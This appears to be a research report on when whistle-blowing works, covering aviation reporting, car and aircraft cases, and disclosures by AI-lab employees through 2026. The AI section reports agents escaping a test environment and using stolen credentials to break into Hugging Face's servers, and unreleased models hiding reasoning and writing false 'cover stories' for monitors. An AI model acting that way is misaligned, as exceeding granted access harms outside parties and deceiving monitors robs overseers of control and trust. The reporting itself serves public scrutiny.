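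A pilot who strays from her assigned altitude can send NASA a form with her name on a separate strip. NASA stamps the strip, returns it as a receipt and removes anything else that could identify her. In *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA promises not to use the report against her. If the agency learns of the mistake some other way, it will waive the penalty as long as she broke the rule by accident, reported it within 10 days and had no violation on her record in the previous five years. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes those reports on with names attached. The FAA says NASA has never breached confidentiality.

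People evidently trust the system. NASA's newsletter, *CALLBACK*, says it has received more than 2.3 million reports and now gets over 10,000 in a typical month. Most describe mistakes and near misses, which are much easier to report than an employer's misconduct.

The reports have some effect. According to Connell, NASA sent 2,100 safety alerts to the FAA, companies and others between 2007 and 2016 and received 887 responses. In about a third of the responses, the recipient had acted or begun to act because of the alert. In about a fifth, the recipient disputed the facts. NASA does not verify reports, as its *ASRS Database Online* page explains, so someone else has to investigate.

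The system can catch a design hazard once an aircraft is in use. Connell describes an alert that mechanics could easily misconnect the engine fire-extinguishing pipes on the Embraer 170 airliner. In the worst case, a crew would have been unable to put out an engine fire.

Factory and design staff are less likely to benefit. Anyone may file a report, but NASA's *Electronic Report Submission (ERS)* page has forms for pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and drone operators, and none specifically for people who design or build aircraft. NASA also removes company names. A report about a confusing approach to an airport is just as useful without them, but if Ed Pierson had reported the strain at Boeing's Renton factory, readers would not have known which factory he meant. The FAA could not have used his report to penalise Boeing, and the system would not have protected him from his employer.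 Connell's slides state that it is not a whistle-blowing system. The programme that Boeing, its machinists' union and the FAA run in Washington state suits factory workers better, because the people who receive a report can find the production line and change what happens there.

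## Which conditions made disclosure work?

Insiders who warned about a car, aircraft or spacecraft were most often heard when they took documents to someone outside the firm who could demand more documents, though no single condition decided whether a warning worked. The few warnings that came in time mostly concerned a specific part that the firm could check and repair, or a product already out of use after an accident. Research on larger samples supports some of this, but also suggests that famous cases make internal channels look less effective, and disclosers more accurate, than they are.

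### Thirty well-known whistle-blowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 people drawn at random from lists of notable whistle-blowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, span 15 industries and include that of John Barnett of Boeing. Beri and Baker typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews and news reports. A fifth of the cases involved safety violations, and slightly more involved fraud.

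Of the 30, 15 made their first report inside the organisation and 15 outside it. At least 25 (83%) made their last report outside, so at least 10 of the 15 who started inside later reported outside, as Barnett did.

Between 57% and 67% of the whistle-blowers suffered retaliation. (The figure is a range because a few cases were unclear in the sources.) Employers unjustly dismissed 20% to 30% of them, and at least four people received death threats. Whistle-blowing damaged the careers of about half and helped those of 17% to 30%.

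At least two-thirds of these whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it, so the former Takata employees who kept quiet for ten years were unusual. At least 40% of the whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act on what they reported.

The lists are not a fair sample of all whistle-blowers because, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, they contain only successful reports and favour famous ones. This affects the figures on reporting channels most, since an engineer whose manager fixes a hazard after one memo has no reason to go outside the firm and will not appear on a list of notable whistle-blowers. Even in a fair sample, 30 cases would leave a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either side of the 50% figure.

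Beri and Baker point out that an earlier study without this bias also found people moving towards external channels, so the movement is probably real. But the 83% does not measure how often internal channels fail.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

A study can avoid part of this problem by starting with the wrongdoing and then looking for the person who exposed it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, collected 216 alleged frauds at large US companies from shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. They left out suits that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. They read roughly 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed the fraud.

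Employees accounted for 17% of the cases, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. Journalists accounted for 13%, or 24% when the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements. Employees may have secretly tipped off some of those journalists, so their true share could be higher.

The study also offers some of the best evidence that money encourages insiders to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who report fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. These rewards are more likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds and 14% of those in other industries. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how heavily each industry was regulated and how many layers of management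 its firms had. Rewards did not seem to attract baseless claims, since a smaller share of suits were frivolous in healthcare than in other industries. Healthcare may still differ from other industries in ways the study did not measure.

The researchers found no sign that the employee protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate fraud, had an effect. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. That is higher than Beri and Baker's figure, partly because it counts changes in duties and relies on the employees' own allegations.

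### Reports that stay inside the firm

Most internal reports never reach a newspaper or a court. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses records of nearly two million of them from more than 1,000 companies listed on US stock markets. The records came from NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines for other firms. More than half of the reports were about personnel matters such as harassment. About 150,000 (8.1%) were about workplace safety, though many of these probably concerned dangers to staff rather than customers.

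Companies that received more reports later had fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less to resolve them. *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the researchers' summary of an earlier version of the study, compares companies whose use of their reporting systems differed by one standard deviation (a typical difference between companies). The company that used its system more had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

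Companies with busier hotlines did not have more lawsuits, as we would expect if the number of reports reflected the amount of wrongdoing. Stubben and Welch think that reports let managers deal with problems early. The study cannot rule out that well-run companies both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons.

Few hotline reports can be a bad sign. Miceli and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which managers assume that most complaints are frivolous and ignore valid ones. Employees conclude that reporting is useless and stop, so managers hear about even fewer problems they could correct. Something similar may explain why the FAA received so few whistle-blower reports about Boeing in the year before the door plug blowout.

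### When does a firm give in?

Near argued in 1995 that it was wrong to encourage whistle-blowing without knowing something about what makes it effective. The definition she developed with Marcia Miceli, which Al-Thani and Wright (2026) summarise in *Whistleblowing in financial practice*, requires that the wrongdoing stop within a reasonable time and at least partly because of the report. The four tests used here cover whether the wrongdoing stopped within a reasonable time, but not whether the disclosure caused the correction.

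Near and Miceli explained the success or failure of whistle-blowing in terms of power. A whistle-blower tries to persuade the people who control an organisation to act against some of its members. Those people are more likely to agree if they need the whistle-blower and can manage without the practice she objects to. *What Difference Can One Person Make?* (2005) reports survey data that support this. The organisation's dependence on the whistle-blower and on the wrongdoing predicted whether a report was effective, while the whistle-blower's demographic characteristics did not.

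Several of the engineering cases fit this theory. GM could replace the badly fitting fasteners that Courtland Kelley found without giving up anything it valued, and it did. Boeing stood to lose a great deal of money if MCAS led the FAA to require simulator training, and it kept MCAS out of the manual. But the GM ignition switch is a serious problem for the theory. Changing the key would have been very cheap, so GM hardly depended on the old design, yet it rejected the change. Its committees saw little reason to spend even that much on what they considered an inconvenience.

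Whistle-blower laws seem to change firms' behaviour less than one might hope. *Explaining the Whistle-Blowing Process* describes three sets of studies, one of which compared states with and without such laws. Legal procedures did not appear to make organisations respond better to reports, while organisations' own procedures had more positive effects. But organisations that write good procedures may be the ones already inclined to listen.

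Apaza and Chang, in *Effective Whistleblowing Conceptual Framework*, name five factors that affect whether whistleblowing works: whether the report is internal or external, the role of the media, documentary evidence, the form of retaliation, and legal protection. Their list does not include timing, which matters a great deal when thousands of people are already using a dangerous part.

### What famous cases leave out

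A list of known cases can be badly misleading. Suppose 100 engineers each report a different hazard to their managers, and 80 are right. The firms fix 60 of the real hazards and ignore the other 20. Ten of the ignored engineers go to a regulator or a newspaper and become well known, so the list includes them but leaves out the 60 reports that led to a fix.

A researcher who studies only those ten will find that every internal report failed and every engineer was right, because the sample omits the 60 hazards that firms fixed quietly and the 20 false alarms. Across all the reports, the internal channel worked for 75% of the real hazards, and one engineer in five was mistaken. The sample gives a misleading picture even if the researcher makes no error in any individual case.

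Luck also affects who is on the list. If the risk of failure was at the low end of the statisticians' later estimate, Challenger's joints were likely to hold. If they had held, Roger Boisjoly might be unknown, or known at Thiokol as the engineer who tried to stop a successful launch. Other engineers may have given equally good warnings before flights that went well.

Known cases probably also have better evidence than average. *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (Miceli and Near, 1985) reports a survey of nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations. Those who had seen wrongdoing were more likely to report it if it was serious and they had convincing evidence. People with only a suspicion tend to keep it to themselves, so it is hard to learn from reported cases what happens to people with weak evidence.

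*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times, although some measures of fraud put the share at around half. The estimate relies on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, after which its former clients came under extra scrutiny and frauds that had already begun became more likely to come to light. It would be hard to make a similar estimate for concealed safety tradeoffs, because no comparable event has forced outsiders to re-examine a large group of manufacturers at once.

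The number of mistaken warnings is just as uncertain. Miceli and colleagues note that researchers have rarely studied how many complaints are valid. People who receive complaints often think very few are valid, but the limited data suggest that many more have substance.

### Seven conditions and their counterexamples

The table lists seven conditions that might make a disclosure work. The last column gives the stage at which each seemed to matter most.

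| Condition | Supporting case | Hardest counterexample | Where it mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary evidence | Kim took Hyundai's own quality report to NHTSA | Thiokol had test results on cold O-rings before the Challenger launch | Being heard and corroborated |
| Several independent witnesses | Engineers explained MCAS to the Seattle Times | Many Audi owners described the same fault, and most were wrong | Corroboration |
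| A recipient with power to compel evidence | The Challenger commission obtained NASA's and Thiokol's records | NHTSA let GM decline to explain fatal crashes | Being heard and corroborated |
| A technically able regulator | FAA inspectors confirmed part of Barnett's account | The FAA predicted more MAX crashes and let it keep flying | Corroboration |
| A visible accident | The Challenger engineers got a hearing after the explosion | Regulators did not ground the MAX after the first crash | Being heard |
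| Time left before commitment | Kelley found fuel leaks in new GM vehicles | A NASA engineer objected to the booster joint in 1977 | Preventing harm |
| Security for the discloser | Oakley held back after GM sidelined Kelley | Kim won recalls although Hyundai fired him | Whether anyone speaks |

Internal company documents made Kim and Harley Copp of Ford much harder to dismiss. Ed Pierson's warning about Boeing's Renton factory rested mainly on what he had seen, and the executive he met did not change course.

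But Thiokol's engineers also had documents, including test results showing how slowly a cold O-ring recovered its shape, and their managers still approved the launch. After the accident, largely the same evidence helped discredit that decision, because the engineers no longer had to prove the joint would fail.

Witnesses who are independent of one another can still make the same mistake. Most of the Audi drivers had never met, but the cars' pedal layout could have misled them all in the same way, and publicity gave them a ready explanation. The engineers who spoke to the Seattle Times were more useful because they knew different parts of the MCAS story and Boeing's records could confirm what they said.

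Someone also has to connect the accounts. By 2007, NHTSA had several reports of airbag failures in GM cars, but it did not connect them.

**Power to compel.** A recipient who can demand records can find out what the insider didn't see. Allan McDonald told the Challenger commission about one conversation, and it could then question everyone who had taken part. The lawyers who sued Ford and GM used court orders in a similar way. But agencies don't always use their legal power. NHTSA did not press GM for answers about fatal crashes, and it pursued Hyundai much harder only after Congress had criticised the agency.

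A regulator needs technical expertise to recognise a real hazard and reject a false one. The government study of sudden acceleration showed that a theory blaming Audi's transmission was wrong, and FAA inspectors could check Barnett's claim that a Boeing factory had lost defective parts. NHTSA staff lacked some of this expertise and failed to connect a stalled engine with a disabled airbag.

But expertise did not make the FAA ground the 737 MAX after the first crash, even though the agency itself estimated that more crashes would follow without a fix. NASA also had capable engineers, and some of them objected to the shuttle's booster joint nearly a decade before it failed. Both agencies understood much of the danger, so better experts would probably not have changed their decisions.

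**A visible accident.** The Challenger case comes close to a natural experiment, because the engineers had much the same evidence before and after the explosion but got a serious hearing only afterwards. An accident is not always enough, though. People could attribute the first MAX crash to a badly repaired sensor or to the crew, and regulators grounded the fleet only after a second crash. A famous accident is not necessary either, since Kelley and Kim both saw recalls grow without one.

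**Time.** Early warnings should work better, partly because early changes cost less. Kelley's fuel leaks were relatively cheap to deal with because GM had to recall only about 136,000 vehicles. Lack of time hurt the Thiokol engineers, who had only hours to prepare their charts.

Yet more of the early warnings in these cases failed than succeeded. Leon Ray called the booster joint unacceptable in 1977, years before the shuttle first flew. A Boeing employee questioned MCAS in 2015, before the company had delivered any MAX. This is weak evidence against early warnings, because the successful ones are the most likely to be missing from the cases. If Boeing had added a second sensor to MCAS in 2015, hardly anyone outside the company would know that an employee had asked about it.

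**Security.** Fear of retaliation seems to affect whether people speak more than whether they succeed. The clearest example is Steven Oakley's caution after GM sidelined Kelley. Fear of retaliation was a deterrent for at least 43% of Beri and Baker's whistle-blowers, all of whom spoke anyway. Once Kim had given his evidence to NHTSA, Hyundai could not take it back by firing him. Similarly, Congress protected McDonald only after he had testified.

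### Being heard and preventing harm

The insiders who were taken seriously had usually reached someone who would not have to pay for the correction. Kim went to NHTSA, McDonald to a commission, Copp to a jury, and the Boeing engineers to a newspaper. Kelley, the main exception, persuaded GM's own managers, but he had photographs and reports from dealers and had threatened to go to the government.

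A hearing often came too late. The disclosures that seem to have come before further harm fall into two groups. The first group concerned specific faults, and includes Kelley's and Joshua Dean's reports of wrong-sized fasteners and badly drilled holes. An inspector could confirm such a fault by looking at the part, and the firm could repair it without redesigning the product. Most of Barnett's complaints were also about specific faults, although the FAA confirmed only some of them.

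In the other group, an accident had already taken the product out of service. The shuttle fleet was grounded when the Thiokol engineers testified, and the MAX was grounded within days of the Seattle Times investigation. NASA and Boeing had to show that their designs were safe before flights could resume, so an insider's partial evidence was enough to keep a safety question unresolved. While a product is in service, the insider usually has to prove that it is dangerous, which is much harder for someone who has only some of the facts.

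Fewer disclosures clearly worked if, as Near and Miceli require, they must have helped cause the correction. NASA would probably have found the faulty joint without the engineers, and Boeing was already changing MCAS when employees spoke to the Seattle Times. Kelley and Kim have the strongest claims to have prevented harm, but their companies might eventually have recalled the same vehicles anyway, and any crashes they prevented can't be counted.

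### What survives the small sample

Seven conditions that can each be present or absent make 128 combinations. The cases include only about twenty disclosures, so most combinations never occur, and it is impossible to calculate how much each condition contributes. The cases also influenced one another. Oakley kept quiet because of Kelley, and NHTSA was more receptive to Kim because of its earlier failure over GM.

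Even in a small sample, one clear counterexample can show that a condition does not guarantee success, and every condition in the table except security has one. A single case can also show that a condition is not necessary. Kelley and Kim saw recalls grow without a famous accident, and Kim had no job security. These conclusions require the facts of a few cases to be right, but the cases don't have to be typical.

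Larger studies support three other conclusions. People who report wrongdoing often report internally first and then go outside the organisation. Retaliation is common against those whose names become public, though probably less common against people who make routine internal reports. Large rewards seem to bring more employees forward, at least for fraud against the government.

The recipient's own interests explain more of these cases than any of the seven conditions does, though their importance is less certain. Managers who were protecting a launch date or a sales promise discounted evidence that persuaded a commission, a jury or a newly criticised regulator. The survey evidence on organisations' dependence on wrongdoing also supports this explanation. The GM ignition switch case shows its limit, since a firm can also reject a cheap repair because it has misunderstood the danger.

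We cannot tell from these cases whether external channels work better than internal ones, because they mostly compare internal reports that failed with external reports that became famous. A fair test would need a firm's complete file of hazard reports, including those it acted on quietly and those that turned out to be mistaken. Stubben and Welch came closest, with nearly two million internal reports, but for privacy reasons they could not read what employees had written.

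## What have employees of frontier AI developers disclosed, and what followed?

In May 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released most of its former employees from contracts that stopped them from criticising it, after one employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and the press published the terms. Since then, staff at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic have made much larger claims, including that their technology could kill everyone. These warnings reached far more people than the contract dispute did and led to calls for new laws. But outsiders can't easily check them, and it is too early to say whether they have made any AI system safer.

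### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kokotajlo worked on AI governance at OpenAI and left in the spring of 2024, having lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its models grew more capable. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, an account of 22 cases by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistle-blowers. He declined to sign and said so on LessWrong, an online forum.

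On 17 May Vox published the terms, which also barred people who signed from mentioning that the agreement existed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he had not known about the threat to equity and that the company had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained the threat. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from the promise, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

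According to calculations in a LessWrong post cited by AIWI, the agreements had bound more than 500 people for life, and only five had publicly confirmed their release. Five is probably a poor guide to how many are free to speak, because most former employees have no reason to announce their release.

The contracts corroborated Kokotajlo's claim, and OpenAI could correct the problem by email. The correction came late for people who had kept quiet for years. It removed an obstacle to disclosure rather than a hazard in a product, so its effect on safety depends on what former employees have said since.

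### The Right to Warn letter and the SEC complaint

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and six stayed anonymous. The letter argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have little obligation to share it. It also argued that ordinary whistle-blower laws were not enough, because they focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

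The letter asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements against people who raise concerns about risks, set up an anonymous way to raise those concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and tolerate open criticism. Its boldest request was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed debate was crucial, and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

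AIWI credits Kokotajlo and the letter with influencing SB 53, the 2025 California law that gave some AI employees whistle-blower protection. But in its longer account, the group acknowledges that the direct link is unknown.

In July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI insiders had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its permission before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up any award for doing so. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations.

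OpenAI said it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, and it published its whistleblowing policy a few months later. It is unclear what the SEC did with the complaint, because the agency keeps most of its investigations confidential.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team for controlling future AI systems, in April 2024. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most valuable secrets. By his account, he sent the memo to some board members after a serious security incident, and the company gave him a formal warning for it.

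Aschenbrenner said OpenAI dismissed him for leaking a planning document about future safety measures, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed the sensitive parts and that sharing such drafts was normal. He also said the company told him he would have received only a warning if not for the security memo.

OpenAI told the New York Times that it appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation." It also disputed his description of its security. The newspaper had learned that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023, and that the company had told its staff and board but not the public. The breach supports Aschenbrenner's general worry about security, but OpenAI said it had dealt with the breach before he joined, and it is not evidence of why the company fired him.

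Both sides agree that he sent the memo and that OpenAI accused him of leaking, but they disagree about which led to his firing. Only the company's internal records could show which it was.

### Complaints about particular products

Some disclosures concern a specific product or test, which makes them easier to assess. Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, found that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, produced violent and sexualised pictures. He raised the problem internally, then went to the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate. AIWI reports that Microsoft kept the product on sale but updated some of its safety features, and that Jones still works there.

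AIWI also lists 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which anonymous insiders went to journalists. In one, somebody gave Reuters a 200-page Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to engage children in romantic or sensual conversations. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Forty-four state attorneys general then wrote to AI companies, and a Senate investigation followed.

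In another case, people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times in April 2025 that the company had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. They also said it had tested earlier versions of models rather than the ones it released. One said that testers of an older model had found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation, and unlike Meta, it did not agree that anything needed correcting. The efficiency gains may not have made up for the lost time. If the sources were right, OpenAI accepted less safety testing in return for earlier launches.

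AIWI found that all six of its named cases had some effect on the company. This finding is limited because the group chose its 22 cases from more than 70, counts extra public scrutiny as an effect, and did not ask the companies for their side.

In February 2026 anonymous insiders said that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, emails and documents. The team used it to compare news reports with internal records and work out which employees could have known the leaked information. An anonymous source at an AI company may therefore be easier to identify than one at a carmaker was in the 1970s.

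### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years in the industry, mostly at OpenAI, and had joined Anthropic four months earlier. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives."

Stanciuc (2026) sets out Coxon's reasoning in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon thought both companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, though he did not claim it was fake. In his account, researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

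Coxon relied mainly on his own experience of what colleagues believed. He gave up his equity, which suggests he was sincere. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said in an interview for Mills (2026), *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He was arguing from incentives, and an investigator would still need to know which corners Anthropic had cut.

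Coxon's colleagues supported him almost at once. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct. His personal estimate of the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade was more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling AI much more capable than people. He considered current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (September 2026).

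Hubinger's reply is strong evidence that people at Anthropic hold this belief, but much weaker evidence that it is true. He and Coxon had access to similar information and worked among people with similar views, so they could be making the same mistake. They could also both be right, and few outsiders know enough about unreleased models to tell.

The post had more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Solender reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) that dozens of members of Congress called for action. Representative Ted Lieu of California promoted a bill that would require AI systems to have a "kill switch". That month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, but it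 has not become law.

Congressional leaders showed less urgency, and the House was due to sit for only four more days before the November elections. One senior Democrat told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. New York City Council, which was considering several AI bills, called Coxon to testify on 5 October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

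### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with 12 launches. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. He thought the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and that the leading AI companies needed to be as rigorous as nuclear power plants.

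He mainly criticized OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). His example was a break-in that July, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment. They used stolen credentials to get into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and look for information they needed for a task.

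Unlike Coxon, Robinson could point to a documented failure that OpenAI had already admitted. One incident cannot establish that the whole culture is broken, but Robinson had seen a dozen launches from inside the company. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

It is hard to credit Robinson with any of the changes that followed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a pause in training the company's most capable models and new requirements for evidence that a model is safe. The pause ended on 1 October, two days before his essay appeared, and the company had other reasons to tighten its rules, including the Hugging Face break-in. Robinson may have argued for such changes while he worked there, but there is no public record of it.

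### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety, around the end of September 2026. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October, and OpenAI said then that the three had mishandled sensitive information. A week later, they published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies.

The most serious dispute is about METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He wrote, "Talking to METR was my job" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

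Wang says the company's reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's email. She, Korbak and Balesni write in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that she had received access for recruiting work and later asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. They say that when she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

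Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which safety staff or other AI systems can read for signs of trouble. This works only while the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. According to the letter, Balesni coordinated with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

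OpenAI rejects that, saying in a statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (quoted in Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies, and told Forlini that there was a pattern of misconduct. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation, and it has not published the specific violations. It may have good reasons, since the details could be confidential or matter in a lawsuit, but without them outsiders have little to check.

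Korbak and colleagues wrote that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time". If so, the rules may have been unclear, and Korbak could have followed them as he understood them while managers concluded that he had broken them. Comparing OpenAI's written policy from that summer with his messages to METR would do much to settle whether he broke the rules. METR could also say whether he told its staff anything he should not have.

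The researchers deny leaking information for a September article in The Information about a design in OpenAI's Astra model that is harder to monitor. They point out that the article damaged their own work on limits that several companies could accept. They mention rumours about a board-level memo, which they say nobody at OpenAI raised with them.

This case resembles Aschenbrenner's. Both times, OpenAI dismissed safety staff over information shared outside the company, the staff said they had removed anything sensitive, and the company denied that the staff's safety concerns were the reason. Two similar disputes make it more plausible that OpenAI's rules on outside contact are unclear or that it applies them selectively. Such disputes would also be expected if safety researchers, whose work involves outside experts, break confidentiality rules more often than other staff.

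In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to give outside auditors the access Altman had promised on 12 September, keep its models monitorable, and write down how employees may work with outside safety groups. By their account, 394 OpenAI employees had signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition that also sought a change of course in the industry and took its theme from a term Wang had coined.

On one point, OpenAI has since moved in the direction they wanted. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development. But the letter quotes him as already wanting to avoid "a race into unmonitorable architectures", so he may not have needed persuading.

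### The Axios report

The researchers feared their dismissal would frighten colleagues into silence, but six weeks later more than two dozen people talked to Axios. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Her sources said these models were difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

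Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Several said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared the executives would choose profit over safety.

In the responses Mills printed, neither company denied the account. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson added that the company had already delayed training one recent model to improve security.

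Axios had two dozen sources, a lot for one article, but published no test results or internal documents with their claims, and "many employees" could mean a few dozen or most of the staff. The sources were people familiar with the internal debates, and some of those quoted on whether to train new models worked outside the two companies. Two days later, Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026) described all the sources as employees.

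Public evidence supports parts of the report. Anthropic used an unreleased version of its Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, so its internal models can do more than its public ones. The Hugging Face break-in showed that OpenAI had failed to contain its agents at least once. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), found that this released model was better than its predecessor in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. None of this shows that the newest internal models can't be controlled.

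### Specific facts and general warnings

The disclosures that led to a clear correction were about specific facts. Kokotajlo objected to a contract and Meta's source supplied a document, and both companies withdrew the offending text soon after reporters asked about it. Jones had pictures he could show as evidence. These problems, like the faulty car and aircraft parts, were relatively easy to check and fix.

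Coxon and Robinson asked for much more. Slowing down would hurt an AI company far more than rewriting a contract, and the company may believe that a less careful rival would take its place. Their warnings were also harder to verify, because nobody can look up whether AI will kill people within a decade. But they brought the direction of the whole industry to legislators' attention, which no complaint about a contract could have done.

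A specific disclosure can also fail to change what a company does. The report that OpenAI had shortened its safety tests could be checked, but the company defended the shorter tests, and no regulator is known to have made it change them.

The table applies the four tests. "Too early" means that the harm the insiders feared has not happened and could still happen.

| Disclosure | Kind | Heard? | Corroborated? | Corrected? | In time? |
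|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo on exit agreements, 2024 | Specific | Yes | Yes, by OpenAI's documents | Yes | Partly |
| Right to Warn letter, 2024 | General | Partly | Partly, by the exit agreements | Partly, by later law | Too early |
| Complaint to the SEC, 2024 | Specific | Unclear | Unclear | Partly | Unclear |
| Aschenbrenner on security, 2023–24 | Specific | By board members, he says | Partly, by the 2023 breach | Unclear | Unclear |
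| Jones on Copilot Designer, 2024 | Specific | Yes | Apparently | Partly | Partly |
| Insiders on OpenAI's testing, 2025 | Specific | Not visibly | Partly | Not visibly | Too early |
| Source of Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | Specific | Yes | Yes, by Meta | Yes | Unclear |
| Coxon on the AI race, 2026 | General | Yes, by some legislators | Only that colleagues agree | Not yet | Too early |
| Robinson on OpenAI's culture, 2026 | General | Unclear | Partly, by the July break-in | Unclear | Too early |
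| Korbak, Wang and Balesni's letter, 2026 | Both | Unclear | Partly, on monitorability | Unclear | Too early |
| Sources for the Axios report, 2026 | Both | Unclear | Partly | Not yet | Too early |

Some of the "too early" entries may never change to "yes". If AI companies slow down and no catastrophe follows, Coxon's supporters will say his warning worked, and his critics will say there was never any danger. The fourth test can't show who is right, because it was designed for hazards like leaking fuel tanks, which leave evidence such as burned cars if nobody fixes them.

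## Which reporting channels do AI developers' employees have now?

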